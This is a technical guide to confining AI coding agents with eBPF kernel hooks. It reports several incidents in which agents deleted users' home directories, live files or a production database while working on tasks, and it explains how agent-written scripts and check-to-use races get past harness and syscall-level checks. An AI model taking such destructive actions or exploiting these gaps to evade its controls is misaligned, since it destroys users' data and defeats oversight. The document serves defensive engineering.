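# Restricting file deletion and network connections by AI agents with eBPF on Linux

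## Why the limits are set in the kernel, and how eBPF works

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it run commands on a computer. It reads files, writes and runs programs, and opens network connections, often with nobody watching each step. On Linux it has the rights of the user who started it, so it can delete any file that user can delete.

eBPF is a facility of the Linux kernel, the privileged core of the operating system through which every program reaches files and the network. It runs small, checked programs inside the kernel when chosen events occur, and some of these programs can refuse the event. With it an administrator can forbid one agent to delete anything in a given directory, or to connect to any address outside an approved list, while the other programs on the machine carry on as before.

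In July 2026 OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files while working in Codex, the company's coding agent. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2026), that in most of the cases the user had given Codex full access and turned off the sandbox that normally restricts its commands. The model then tried to set HOME, the variable that holds the path of the user's home directory, to a temporary directory, and deleted the real home directory by mistake. OpenAI said that this should not happen even in the unprotected mode, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*.

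Data can also be lost without any local deletion. On 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* reports the founder's account that the agent did this with a single call to the company's cloud provider. Blocking local file deletion would not have prevented the loss, but blocking the connection to the provider might have.

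### Tool calls and what they set off

The model in an agent acts on the machine only through tool calls, which are structured text requesting an action such as a shell command. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out these requests. The harness is therefore the obvious place for a check, since it can search each tool call for `rm` and block any that contain it.

Suppose, though, that the agent writes a script that deletes files, `cleanup.py`, and then requests `python cleanup.py`. The second tool call contains no deletion, because the deletion happens later, inside the Python process, where the harness can't observe it. A build file, a test suite or a compiled program can do the same. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that enforces agents' rules with eBPF, gives the example of a `git commit` inside a script that the agent wrote earlier.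 In the paper's tests, tool-call checks caught almost none of the violations reached through a harmless-looking entry point. The kernel handles a deletion whichever program requests it, because ordinary programs have no other way to remove a file.

In one such case, from September 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote its own cleanup script, which deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*. The only evidence is one developer's Reddit post, since deleted. The machine ran Windows, and TechRadar's *I broke something* explains that the cleanup followed 614 junctions (folders that point to another location) into the developer's working files. Linux has similar links, and a script can make the same mistake with them.

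Even a deletion command that the harness can see can be hard to judge from its text. If a command reads `rm -rf "$WORKDIR"`, the harness has only the variable's name, because the shell substitutes the value later. The Codex deletions depended on the value of HOME, and in a way so did an accident of August 2026 described in Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. Claude was testing a safeguard, and the test correctly marked the home directory as a dangerous target. The test's cleanup step then reused the same variable name and deleted that directory. By the time a deletion reaches the kernel, the shell has replaced every variable, so the kernel receives a path.

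The kernel has no information about why an agent takes an action. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which describes an eBPF tool that records what agents do, points out that a system-level monitor cannot tell an agent writing a data-analysis script from a hijacked agent writing a malicious one. When the kernel refuses an operation, the program gets only an error number, which doesn't identify the rule it broke. Kernel rules therefore suit limits that hold whatever the agent's purpose, such as "delete nothing under this directory".

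### What projects ask of their agents

Developers now write rules for agents in files named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which the harness passes to the model. For ActPlane, Zheng and colleagues collected 84 of these files from 64 popular public repositories in May 2026 and split them into 2,116 statements. They classed 1,361 of the statements (64%) as policies, meaning that the statement requires, forbids or sets conditions on something the agent does, and the rest as description. They then sorted the policies by what a machine would need in order to decide whether the agent had complied.

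| What the decision needs | Share of the 1,361 policies | Example from the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement of reasoning or style | 17% | "Always explain your reasoning before changes." |
| The contents of a file | 38% | "Prefer const over let." |
| One event | 29% | "Never push to main directly." |
| Several events, in order or linked by data | 16% | "Run the full test suite before committing." |

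The last three rows make up the 83% of policies that the survey counts as visible to the system. Kernel rules can enforce fewer than that, because checking the largest group requires reading file contents, which ActPlane leaves to other tools. ActPlane can enforce 607 policies at kernel events, or about 45% of the total. Few of the system-visible policies are ready to use as written, because only 26% named every path and command they depended on. Most of the others required knowledge of the project.

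Cloudflare's moltworker repository, for example, has a rule never to delete data in R2, the company's cloud storage. The storage appears on the machine as an ordinary directory, so deleting a file there deletes the stored original. In ActPlane's language, the rule becomes a block on `unlink` for everything under `/data/moltbot/`, a path that a person or an agent first had to find. The kernel can check this rule using a single event.

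The survey has two weaknesses. Its sample favours recent AI-agent projects, and language models extracted and labelled the statements, with people checking a sample of 100. The surveyed projects rarely wrote down limits on deletions or network connections. When Zheng and colleagues had a model translate the 607 rules into checks, 60% of the checks concerned running programs and 37% concerned writing files, while network and cleanup operations each made up less than 1%. The argument for blocking deletions and connections rests far more on how much a single one can destroy than on how often projects ask for such limits.

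### The path of `rm data.csv`

A running program is called a process. Each process has its own memory, called user memory, and the kernel has separate memory that the processor prevents ordinary programs from reading or changing. A process can compute with the data in its own memory, but to do anything else, such as open a file or send a packet, it makes a request to the kernel, called a system call (syscall). The request includes a number that identifies the operation and a few arguments.

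When an agent's harness starts a shell with the command `rm data.csv`, the shell typically forks, or makes a copy of itself, and the copy calls `execve` to replace its own program with `rm`. The new process is a child of the shell, which is a child of the harness. These links form a process tree, and a child starts out with its parent's user identity, working directory and open files. AgentSight, by Zheng and colleagues, follows an agent's activity by recording each fork and each `execve`.

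The GNU version of `rm` then makes, among others, these calls:

```
newfstatat(AT_FDCWD, "data.csv", ..., AT_SYMLINK_NOFOLLOW)
unlinkat(AT_FDCWD, "data.csv", 0)
```

The first fetches information about the file. The second, a variant of `unlink`, deletes it. `AT_FDCWD` means that the path starts from the current working directory. On a common 64-bit PC, the second call goes as follows:

1. `rm` places the number of the call, 263, in one processor register and the arguments in others. The text "data.csv" stays in user memory, and the register holds only its address.
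2. A special instruction switches the processor into kernel mode and jumps to a fixed entry point. The kernel looks up number 263 in a table and runs the matching function.
3. The kernel copies the text of the path into its own memory. Until it does so, another thread of the same program could still change the text.
4. It follows the path, directory by directory, to the directory that contains the name `data.csv`, and finds the file to which the name leads.
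5. It checks permissions. Deleting a name requires write and search permission on the directory, and no permission on the file itself, so marking `data.csv` read-only does not protect it from deletion.
6. It calls the security hooks for deletion, of which more below.
7. The filesystem removes the name. The kernel returns 0, or an error number if any earlier step failed, and the processor switches back to `rm`.

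The wording of step 7 matters because Linux stores a file separately from its names. Each file has a record called an inode, which holds its owner, its permissions and the location of its data. A directory is a table that pairs names with inodes, and one inode can have several names, in several directories. `unlinkat` removes one of these pairs. The filesystem frees the data only when no names remain and no process has the file open.

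When a process opens a file, it gets back a small number, the file descriptor, which it uses for every later read or write, so the kernel does not look up the path again. If another program had `data.csv` open when `rm` ran, it can keep reading the contents. For the same reason, a check on opening files does not affect files that a process already has open. Network connections also use descriptors. A program creates a socket, receives a descriptor for it, and passes that descriptor to `connect` with the destination address.

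Linux can also put processes into control groups, or cgroups. An administrator creates a cgroup, limits resources such as memory or processor time, and places a process inside. Any children of that process then start in the same cgroup. Some eBPF network programs attach to a cgroup and act only on the processes in it.

### eBPF programs, maps and privileges

An eBPF program is usually written as a short piece of C. A compiler turns it into bytecode, which consists of instructions for a simple virtual processor, and a loading program passes the bytecode to the kernel through the `bpf` syscall.

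Before the kernel accepts the program, a component called the verifier checks the paths that execution could take. It tracks what each register can contain and rejects the program if any path might run forever, access memory outside the permitted bounds, or call a kernel function that type of program is not allowed to use. These checks make loading an eBPF program into a running kernel much less risky than loading a conventional kernel module, in which one bad pointer can crash the machine. The verifier does not check whether the program does what the administrator intended, so a program that protects the wrong directory can still pass.

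After verification, the kernel normally translates the bytecode into the processor's own instructions. The program does nothing until the loader attaches it to a hook, a point in the kernel where an eBPF program can run. The program then runs each time execution reaches that point and receives a description of the event. The attachment is a kernel object called a link, which lasts only as long as something holds a reference to it. If the loader exits without pinning the link (giving it a name in a special filesystem), the kernel detaches the program and the protection ends without warning.

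An eBPF program's own variables do not persist from one run to the next, so it keeps data it needs later in maps, which both eBPF programs and user-space programs can read and write. Protecting `data.csv` might take one map that lists the inodes of protected directories and another that lists the cgroups in which agents run. The eBPF program checks both maps on each deletion, and a user-space service can add a directory to the first map without reloading anything. The programs, their maps and the service that loads them make up the enforcer.

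Loading an eBPF program requires privileges. Linux divides the powers of root, the administrator account, into units called capabilities. Since version 5.8, one of them, `CAP_BPF`, has covered the basic eBPF operations. A program that blocks file operations also needs `CAP_PERFMON`, and one that filters a cgroup's connections also needs `CAP_NET_ADMIN`. Older kernels require the much broader `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`. The agent must have none of these capabilities and no way to become root, or it could detach the programs and empty the maps. Zheng and colleagues therefore exclude an attacker who has gained `CAP_BPF` from the threats that ActPlane addresses.

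### Security hooks and BPF LSM

Many hooks only report an event. To block an operation, a program must run at a point where the kernel acts on its return value. For file operations, the Linux Security Modules (LSM) framework provides such points. It has several hundred security hooks, each placed just before a sensitive operation. By then the kernel has usually converted the caller's arguments into its own objects, such as inodes. Security modules like SELinux and AppArmor register functions at these hooks, and a function that returns an error stops the operation. The ordinary permission checks still apply, so a module can generally only add restrictions.

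BPF LSM, part of Linux since version 5.7 in 2020, lets eBPF programs attach to the same hooks. Linux kernel documentation's *LSM BPF Programs* (2020) gives an example program for `file_mprotect`, the hook that the kernel calls before it changes the access rights of a region of memory. If an earlier program on the same hook has already refused the change, the example program returns that refusal. Otherwise, it checks whether the region lies inside the heap, where a process keeps data that it creates as it runs, and if so returns -EPERM, "operation not permitted". The documentation describes policies of this sort as system-wide. The hook runs for every process on the machine, so the program must check whether the caller is the agent.

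For `rm data.csv`, the hook is `inode_unlink`. The kernel passes it the directory's inode and the entry to be deleted. If the enforcer's program finds the directory in one map and the caller's cgroup in the other, it returns -EPERM, and the kernel abandons the call before the filesystem changes anything. `rm` prints "cannot remove 'data.csv': Operation not permitted". If the agent had put the deletion in `cleanup.py` instead, Python would have reached the same hook and raised a `PermissionError`.

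## Choosing a hook that can refuse the call

An eBPF program attached to a security hook can stop `rm data.csv`. At most other hooks, the kernel ignores the program's return value, so the program can record every deletion an agent makes but can't prevent it. Five kinds of attachment matter for files and connections.

| Attachment | What the program sees | Can it refuse? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
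| System-call tracepoint | The number of the call and its arguments as the caller passed them, so a path is still an address in user memory | No | Very little, since tracepoints rarely change between kernels |
| Kprobe or function-entry program | The arguments of almost any kernel function | No, not by itself | A function of that name in the running kernel. Function-entry programs also need version 5.5 or later and type information (BTF) built into the kernel |
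| Return-value override | The same as a kprobe | Yes, by returning an error in the function's place | The build option `CONFIG_BPF_KPROBE_OVERRIDE`, and a function that kernel developers have marked for error injection |
| Security hook (BPF LSM) | The kernel's own objects, such as an inode or a directory entry | Yes, before the operation | Version 5.7 or later, the build option `CONFIG_BPF_LSM`, and `bpf` in the list of active security modules |
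| Cgroup socket program | The address and port that a process in the cgroup wants to reach | Yes, but only network operations | A version 2 cgroup and `CAP_NET_ADMIN` |

Tracepoints and kprobes are useful mainly for observing what an agent does. *Hook points*, from the documentation for Tetragon, an open-source tool that monitors and restricts processes with eBPF, compares the two. Kernel developers place tracepoints in the source code and keep them stable, so a program that uses one usually works on the next kernel too. Kprobes reach far more of the kernel, but kernel functions change between versions, so a policy that uses kprobes may not work on another version.

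A policy that watches syscalls also has to hook the right kernel functions. The function for `write` is `__x64_sys_write` on a PC and `__arm64_sys_write` on 64-bit Arm. Tetragon adds the right prefix, but only for the 64-bit version of the call. Many PC kernels also accept calls from 32-bit programs through separate functions, and a policy misses these unless it lists them by their full names. The arguments may also be too little to base a decision on, since `write` receives a file descriptor but no file name. Tetragon can keep a map from descriptors to names, but the policy's author has to make sure it removes each entry when the file closes.

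A security hook for deletion avoids most of this. `unlink`, `unlinkat` and their 32-bit versions all lead to the same kernel function, which calls `inode_unlink` with the directory and the entry already found. Cgroup socket programs are similarly convenient for connections. They run when a process in the cgroup calls `connect`, and if the program returns 0, the caller gets EPERM. They can't block deletions, so an enforcer that covers both needs at least one other kind of hook.

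### How a refusal reaches the caller

A program that refuses deletions at a security hook can be very short. In this sketch, the two functions in the second condition stand for map lookups:

```c
SEC("lsm/inode_unlink")
int BPF_PROG(no_unlink, struct inode *dir, struct dentry *entry, int ret)
{
    if (ret)
        return ret;
    if (caller_is_agent() && is_protected(dir))
        return -EPERM;
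    return 0;
}
```

EPERM is error number 1, and the kernel represents errors as negative numbers, so the program returns -1. The kernel function that called the hook, `security_inode_unlink`, calls each active security module in turn and stops at the first error. It returns the -1 to the deletion code, which skips the filesystem's own removal function and returns the same number. Each calling function does the same until the kernel places the number in the register that holds the syscall's result. In user space, the C library treats a small negative number as an error, stores 1 in the variable `errno` and returns -1 to `rm`, which prints the matching message. Haesbaert's *Signaling from within* describes the same route for Elastic's container security product, which returns EPERM from security hooks where the kernel supports it.

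The kernel stops calling security modules once one returns an error, so a module such as SELinux may refuse a deletion before the eBPF program runs. The enforcer's log can then lack some refused deletions. A few security hooks cannot refuse anything. For instance, `bprm_committed_creds` has no return value and only notifies modules that a new program has received its privileges.

The meaning of the return value depends on how the administrator attaches the program. Newer kernels can attach a security-hook program to a single cgroup, and eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_LSM* warns that 0 then denies the operation and 1 allows it. The final `return 0` in the sketch above, which allows the deletion, would deny it in a cgroup-attached program.

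### Overriding a function's return value

On a kernel without BPF LSM, a kprobe can sometimes block a call with the helper `bpf_override_return`, available since Linux 4.16. According to eBPF Docs' *bpf_override_return*, the helper changes the address at which the processor continues, so a small replacement function runs instead of the probed function and returns the value the eBPF program specified.

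Kernel developers built this helper for error injection, which means making a function fail on purpose to test whether its callers handle the failure. The 2017 patch that introduced the helper lists error injection as the purpose of `CONFIG_BPF_KPROBE_OVERRIDE` and leaves that option off by default. Even with the option on, the helper works only on functions marked `ALLOW_ERROR_INJECTION` in the kernel source.

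The restriction exists because skipping an arbitrary function can crash the machine. The Linux kernel documentation's *Fault injection capabilities infrastructure* sets two conditions for the mark. The function must return an error code that its callers check and recover from, and it must not change any state before its first error return unless it undoes the change. Functions that free memory often fail the first condition. If an override skips one, the caller may continue as if the memory had been freed, and the memory leaks. A function that always takes a lock fails the second, because skipping it would leave the caller running without the lock it expects to hold. The mark also records what kind of value signals failure, because returning an error number where the caller expects a pointer can cause a crash.

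Syscall handler functions meet these conditions because they have done no work on entry and programs already have to expect errors from them. Overriding them is the main stated use of Tetragon's Override action. One example policy makes `symlinkat` return -1 whenever the first argument is `/etc/passwd`. An administrator can find the other marked functions in `/sys/kernel/debug/error_injection/list`.

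However, the path can still change after a check at the start of a syscall. An override there can reliably refuse every `unlinkat` call from an agent, but it is much less reliable at refusing only the calls that name certain files. On Linux 5.7 and later, Tetragon can also override functions whose names begin with `security_`, including `security_inode_unlink`. It does this with a newer kind of eBPF program that runs at function entry and can replace the return value. This override refuses the deletion at the same point as BPF LSM, after the kernel has followed the path.

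The choice of error matters too. Another of Tetragon's examples makes `openat` return error 2, "no such file or directory", for `/etc/passwd`. An agent that believes the file is missing may try to create it. EPERM, "operation not permitted", is a more accurate error for a blocked call.

### The 2026 debate about wider overrides

In May 2026 kernel developers argued about whether the marks should remain. Sasha Levin's *killswitch* patch of 17 May proposed letting root make a chosen kernel function return a fixed value until root lifted the setting or the machine restarted. Levin wanted administrators to be able to switch off a function with a newly published flaw while waiting for a fix. Levin thought BPF override was not enough for this because it works only on marked functions.

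Song Liu, another kernel developer, asked why BPF override should keep the restriction if killswitch could reach any function. Levin answered that the marks prevent accidental crashes during testing and are not a security mechanism. Liu doubted that anyone could separate crash prevention from security, and cited AI agents with sudo access as a reason to worry about what root might do with killswitch. Daniel Borkmann (2026), one of the kernel's eBPF maintainers, agreed with Liu and noted that someone could use killswitch to make `security_file_open` return 0, which would switch off every security module's check on opening files. Paul Moore, who maintains the LSM framework, raised a similar objection with Levin.

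This objection is serious for an enforcer because its refusals pass through functions such as `security_inode_unlink`. An override that worked on any function could disable those refusals while the eBPF programs stayed loaded and appeared to work normally.

Borkmann suggested marking more functions or, preferably, adding security hooks in the parts of the kernel where flaws tend to appear. To show what existing hooks can do, Borkmann posted a short eBPF program that blocks the creation of sockets for AF_ALG, the interface to the kernel's cryptography. Levin replied that adding hooks after each big security problem would never end, since researchers would move on to other parts of the kernel. Liu thought that the existing hooks, with better policies, would cover most cases.

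Levin then used a language model to estimate how many of about 70 recent severe vulnerabilities current hooks could block. The estimate was about 40%. The gaps included device drivers, incoming packet handling, parts of the kernel's packet filter, and cryptography. This quick evaluation concerns flaws inside the kernel, whereas ordinary deletions and connections already pass through security hooks. But one of Levin's gaps does matter for agents. A kernel thread sometimes does the work for a process, so the hook runs with the kernel thread as the current process. A rule that looks up the caller's cgroup would then fail to recognise the agent.

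When It's FOSS reported on killswitch, it was still only a patch on the mailing list and not part of any Linux release.

### Killing the process instead

An eBPF program can use the helper `bpf_send_signal` to send a signal to the process that triggered it. SIGKILL ends the process, and no program can catch or ignore it. The helper works from ordinary kprobes and tracepoints, so it looks like a way to enforce a policy on a kernel where eBPF programs can't refuse an operation. Elastic considered it for this because BPF LSM was fairly new and worked mostly on AMD64 processors.

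To test whether killing a process would block its call, Haesbaert first attached an eBPF program to `vfs_open`, a kernel function for opening files. The program sent SIGKILL to any process that opened a file with a particular name. When `cat` tried to open the file, it died at once and its `openat` call never returned, which looked like a successful block. Haesbaert then deleted the file and ran `touch`, which creates a file if none exists. `touch` died too, but a new, empty file appeared on the disk because the kernel had carried out the call before killing the process.

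Haesbaert then tested other calls in the same way, checking each time whether the operation had taken effect. The process died in every test. The tests of Btrfs, tmpfs (which keeps files in memory) and ext4 ran on Fedora's kernel 6.5.5 on an AMD64 machine, and the XFS tests ran on Amazon Linux's kernel 6.1.55 on a 64-bit Arm machine.

| Call | Btrfs | tmpfs | ext4 | XFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `unlink` | took effect | took effect | took effect | took effect |
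| `rename` | took effect | took effect | took effect | took effect |
| `truncate` | took effect | took effect | took effect | took effect |
| `chmod`, `link`, `mknod` | took effect | took effect | took effect | took effect |
| `write` to a file | took effect | stopped | stopped | stopped |

The variants that end in "at", such as `renameat`, gave the same results. On both kernels, a write to a pipe (a channel between processes) took effect, but a `fork` did not.

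`bpf_send_signal` marks SIGKILL as pending for every thread of the process, but the syscall continues. The kernel checks for pending signals and ends the process only after the syscall has finished, just before returning to user mode. By then, `unlink` has already removed the name. The kernel can't end the process earlier because a process in the middle of a syscall may hold locks that other processes need, and those locks would never be released.

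Writes are different because ext4, tmpfs and XFS check for a pending fatal signal before they start writing, and return an error if they find one. Btrfs does not check, so it completes the write. `fork` fails because the kernel makes a similar check before it creates the new process.

Killing the process at an earlier call does not solve the problem on Btrfs. Haesbaert found that data sometimes still reached a file after the open call that triggered the kill, although this never happened on ext4, tmpfs or XFS. Haesbaert does not consider this a kernel bug.

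The experiment covered only two kernels and four filesystems, so much remains untested, including the layered filesystems that containers commonly use. The results for `write` depend on each filesystem's code, which could change. The results for `unlink`, `rename` and `truncate` are more reliable because they follow from how Linux handles signals in general. They would change only if developers added a check for fatal signals to those operations.

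Suppose an enforcer kills any agent process that deletes a file under a protected directory. `rm -rf` deletes files one at a time, so it removes the first file and is killed before it removes the second. That is much better than losing the whole directory, but the agent may try again and delete another file. A shell reports the kill as exit status 137, as it does when Linux kills a process for using too much memory, so the agent has little reason to suspect a rule. For some operations even one success is too many, because a single `truncate` call can empty a database and a single `rename` can replace a file that had no other copy. If the harness itself makes the forbidden call through a built-in file tool, the kill also ends the agent's session.

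Tetragon can both override a call and send a signal. According to Tetragon's *Enforcement*, SIGKILL ends the process and all its threads before it can use the result of the call, but does not always stop the operation, such as a `write`. The page advises combining the Signal action with Override if the operation must not complete. The override then prevents the damage, and the signal prevents the process from trying something else. This advice is easy to miss because Tetragon's guide to policy actions uses a kill alone in its example policy for protecting `/etc/passwd` from writes. Going by Haesbaert's results, that policy would end the offending process on Btrfs but still let the write through.

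Tetragon also has a NotifyEnforcer action for kernels that cannot attach many kprobes quickly. A program on the general syscall tracepoint checks whether a call breaks the policy. It cannot refuse the call from there, so it notifies a second, simpler program attached to that syscall's function, which overrides the return value, sends a signal or does both.

Refusing the operation is usually enough for an agent, because the file stays safe and the agent can read the error and carry on with permitted work. Killing the process as well makes sense when the attempt itself is a sign that something has gone badly wrong. A security-hook program can do both by sending SIGKILL and then returning -EPERM.

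### Controllable and observable events

An event is controllable if the kernel can stop it before it takes effect, and observable if a program can only report it. Which one applies depends on the hook, so `connect` is controllable through a security hook but only observable through a tracepoint. An ordinary policy file need not show this difference, so an administrator can write "deny" for an event that the kernel cannot block through the hook in use.

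*Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (Galletta, 2026) describes a check based on this distinction that runs before the policy does. The paper presents BPFence, a policy language whose compiler produces eBPF programs. Its policies are stateful, meaning that a decision can depend on what a process did earlier. Each policy has one action (Alert, Deny or Kill), and the compiler works out how the policy could be violated.

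| Violation type | How the violation arises | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|
| C, controllable | A process attempts something that the kernel can refuse | Alert, Deny, Kill |
| O, observable | Something happens that the kernel can only report | Alert |
| T, timeout | A deadline passes without a required event | Alert |

The types are ordered C, O, T, and a policy with several clauses takes the latest type among them. A clause that forbids an event has the type of that event. A clause that forbids an event only after another has occurred takes whichever of the two events' types comes later in the order. A clause that requires a response within a set time has type T, even if every event in it is controllable, because the violation is a missing response and there is no call to refuse.

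In Galletta's main example, a process reads a private SSH key, connects to port 22 (the usual SSH port), and then tries to run a program. The policy allows the first two steps and kills the process at the third. Because all three events are on security hooks, the policy has type C and the compiler accepts the kill action. Adding a clause that requires the process to close every file within five seconds of opening it makes the whole policy type T, which the compiler rejects unless the action is Alert. Moving that clause into a separate policy could preserve the kill action in the original.

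Galletta proves that the types are sound, so if a policy has type C, the kernel can refuse any event that would complete a violation. The types depend on the machine as well as on the policy. A rule against `unlink` has type C where a security hook is available and type O where it is not. The compiler would accept Deny in the first case and otherwise reject it, so an administrator would find out before the agent starts work.

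BPFence is as strict about kills as it is about denials, which fits Elastic's results, since a kill sent from a tracepoint would often come too late. In other ways it is stricter than the kernel requires. It classifies every kprobe as observe-only, although a kprobe can use an override to refuse a call to a marked function. It also rejects Deny if the earlier event in a rule comes from a tracepoint, even where the kernel could refuse the later event, which is the one that breaks the rule.

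The proof also assumes that each event in the policy corresponds to the right hook, but the match is slightly inexact in BPFence's own library. Its `read` event uses the security hook for opening files, so a rule about reading a key applies when a process opens the key file. If a process started with the file already open, reading it would not trigger the event, and the later steps of the rule would never apply.

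## Why checking arguments at the system-call boundary is unreliable

When `rm` calls `unlinkat` to delete `data.csv`, the kernel at first receives only the address of the file name in `rm`'s memory. An eBPF program that runs as the call enters the kernel can read the text at that address and decide whether to allow the deletion. A moment later, the kernel copies the name from the same memory and deletes whatever file the copy leads to, but this copy can differ from the text the eBPF program read.

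Suppose a policy protects `data.csv` and lets the agent delete `scratch.tmp`. A program has two threads, A and B, which share its memory.

| Step | Event | Name in the program's memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thread A calls `unlinkat` with the address of the name | `scratch.tmp` |
| 2 | The check reads the name and allows the call | `scratch.tmp` |
| 3 | Thread B writes another name at the same address | `data.csv` |
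| 4 | The kernel copies the name into its own memory | `data.csv` |
| 5 | The kernel deletes the file | `data.csv` |

This is a check-to-use race, often called TOCTOU ("time of check to time of use"). The protected file is deleted even though the check gave the correct result for the name it read.

The kernel copies the arguments shortly after the check, so ordinary programs rarely change them in between. A program whose threads write file names to the same memory without coordinating has a bug that would cause trouble even without a policy. The race matters more when an agent runs code written to evade the check, such as a malicious package, because that code can try repeatedly. Links, relative paths and memory pages that are not loaded can also lead to wrong decisions about well-behaved programs.

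### Janus and the history of the problem

Putting a check between a program and the kernel's system calls is called system-call interposition, and it is much older than eBPF. *Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) describes what went wrong over several versions of Janus, a sandbox that worked this way. Janus had a kernel module and an ordinary process that held the policy. When a restricted program made a sensitive call, the module put the caller to sleep and sent the details to the policy process, which replied with allow or deny. The caller's other threads, and any other processes that shared its memory, kept running during the wait.

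Only some arguments are open to this race. A program passes numbers, such as flags, in processor registers, which the kernel saves as soon as the call arrives. After that, another process can change the saved values only through a debugging interface. But file names and socket addresses, the arguments that matter most for restricting deletions and connections, stay in user memory until the kernel needs them.

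To make Janus and the kernel read the same bytes, Garfinkel had the module copy names and addresses into kernel memory at the start of the call, then change the caller's registers to point to the copy. The module had fewer than 2,000 lines of code, and about a quarter of them did this. An eBPF program on a syscall tracepoint has no comparable way to make the kernel use the text it checked.

Janus still did not support multithreaded programs, because threads share more than memory. Garfinkel questioned whether checks belonged at the syscall boundary at all, and pointed to the LSM framework, which was then about to become part of Linux. Later work, such as Watson's *Exploiting concurrency vulnerabilities in system call wrappers*, found similar weaknesses in other interposition systems.

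### Wrong records and wrong decisions

A race can cause an eBPF program to misread a system call's arguments. If the program uses them for logging, the log entry can be wrong (a monitoring error). If it uses them to decide whether to block the call, the kernel can carry out a forbidden operation (an enforcement error).

Aqua Security's *Using LSM Hooks with Tracee to Overcome Gaps with Syscall Tracing* describes how Tracee, the company's open-source security monitor, can record that a process ran `/bin/ls` when the kernel ran another program, because the name changed after Tracee read it. To correct such records, Tracee also attaches kprobes to the kernel functions that call security hooks, such as `security_file_open`, and takes the path from there. This makes the log accurate, but an ordinary kprobe cannot block the call.

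A wrong log entry does less harm than a lost file, but it can mislead an administrator investigating an incident. Monitoring is harder than sandboxing in one respect because, as Garfinkel pointed out, a monitor has to interpret whatever a program does, whereas a sandbox can refuse calls that would make the program's later behaviour hard to interpret.

Monitoring errors can also cause enforcement errors. For example, Galletta's SSH policy kills a process at the third step of a sequence only if the process has already read a private key and connected to port 22. If an eBPF program recorded the wrong file name when the process read the key, the policy would allow the third step, even if the check on that step worked perfectly.

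### Reading the name as the call ends

Reading the file name when the system call exits, after the kernel has made its copy, is too late for enforcement because the kernel has already deleted the file. It does not make the log reliable either. In *Hardening eBPF for runtime security*, which draws on five years of work on Datadog's security product, Fournier warns that the calling program's memory can change between the kernel's read and the eBPF program's later read, so the log may contain a name that the kernel never used.

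A successful `execve` replaces the process's memory, so a probe that runs when the call returns can no longer read the original filename there. Return probes can also miss events, because the kernel limits how many can be active at once on a function and skips some when too many calls are in progress. Datadog therefore uses return probes only to add detail to events, not to report them.

### When the name is not in memory

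Reading arguments at entry has a different problem, which can occur without a race. Linux does not keep all of a program's memory in RAM. It may have moved a page to disk because the program has not used it lately, or it may not yet have loaded part of the program's file. When the program touches a missing page, the processor raises a page fault, and the kernel loads the page and lets the program continue.

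Most eBPF programs cannot wait for a missing page to be loaded. Alden (2026) explains in *Tracking when BPF programs may sleep* that eBPF programs originally ran only in atomic contexts, where kernel code must not do anything that delays it, such as waiting for a disk. Most therefore run with page faults disabled. If the page that holds the file name is not in memory, the eBPF program's read fails, although the kernel's own read a moment later will load the page and succeed. A likely case is a file name stored as a constant in the calling program, because the system call may be the first thing to access that page.

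The failure is easy to miss in code such as this, where the last two functions stand for the policy:

```c
char path[64];
bpf_probe_read_user(path, sizeof(path), user_path);
if (is_protected_name(path))
    refuse_call();
```

`bpf_probe_read_user` returns 0 on success and a negative error on failure (eBPF Docs, *Helper function bpf_probe_read_user*), but the code above ignores the result. If the read fails, `path` does not contain the name, so the comparison finds no match and the call goes ahead. The verifier accepts the program because ignoring the error does not endanger the kernel.

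The program can check whether it read the name successfully, but both ways of handling a failed read cause problems. Allowing the call lets some forbidden deletions through. Refusing it makes permitted work fail depending on what is in memory at the time, and the agent gets an error that it may not get on the next attempt.

Trail of Bits' *Pitfalls of relying on eBPF for security monitoring (and some solutions)* recommends saving the address at entry and reading the text later, after the kernel has brought it into memory by using it. The kernel could still move the page out before the eBPF program reads it. Reading later also brings back the problem Fournier describes, because the text may have changed by then. This approach is a reasonable compromise for monitoring, but not for enforcing restrictions.

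Kernel developers have been removing the restriction on page faults. In 2020 they introduced sleepable eBPF programs, which can wait for memory to load and read it with the helper `bpf_copy_from_user`. The Linux kernel's *bpf* commit that added them allowed only security-hook programs and certain function-entry and function-exit programs to sleep, and only on kernel functions known to allow sleeping. In November 2024, as part of version 6.13, the Linux kernel gained the groundwork for syscall tracepoints that can take page faults, but eBPF could not yet use it. Yatsenko (2026), in *bpf*, then proposed patches that would let eBPF programs on those tracepoints sleep.

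Administrators can't yet assume that a given kernel properly supports sleepable eBPF programs at the syscall boundary. The stable 7.1 kernel included one of the patches without most of the others, which caused bugs when attaching eBPF programs to syscall tracepoints. In *Revert mistakenly-picked bpf commit from upstream*, Munduruca (2026) proposed in September to remove that patch from Ubuntu's kernel. Even with full support, a sleepable program only reads the name more reliably, and the name can still change after the program reads it.

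### Paths that come to mean something else

The same path can refer to different files at different times. The name `data.csv` means one file when the working directory is `/home/user/project` and another when it is `/tmp`. Threads of one program normally share a working directory, so one thread can change it with `chdir` while another thread's call is waiting to be allowed or denied. A path that begins with `../` also depends on where the working directory is in the directory tree, and another process may move that directory.

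Symbolic links cause a similar problem. A symbolic link is a file that contains the path of another file or directory, and the kernel follows it automatically. If someone replaces the link after the check, the same path leads elsewhere.

Following all the links first and comparing the resulting full path with the policy doesn't close the race, because any directory on that path may be replaced by a link before the kernel uses it. Garfinkel also considered forbidding the operations that cause the problem.

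| Rule | What it misses |
|---|---|
| Refuse to create links to files outside the policy | Links that already exist, and links that other programs create |
| Refuse to create or rename any link | Renaming a directory, which can change where a relative link leads |
| Refuse to open a path if its last part is a link | Links in earlier parts of the path |

Each rule blocks some legitimate work and still leaves a gap. Garfinkel doubted that restrictions on calls could ever solve the problem in general.

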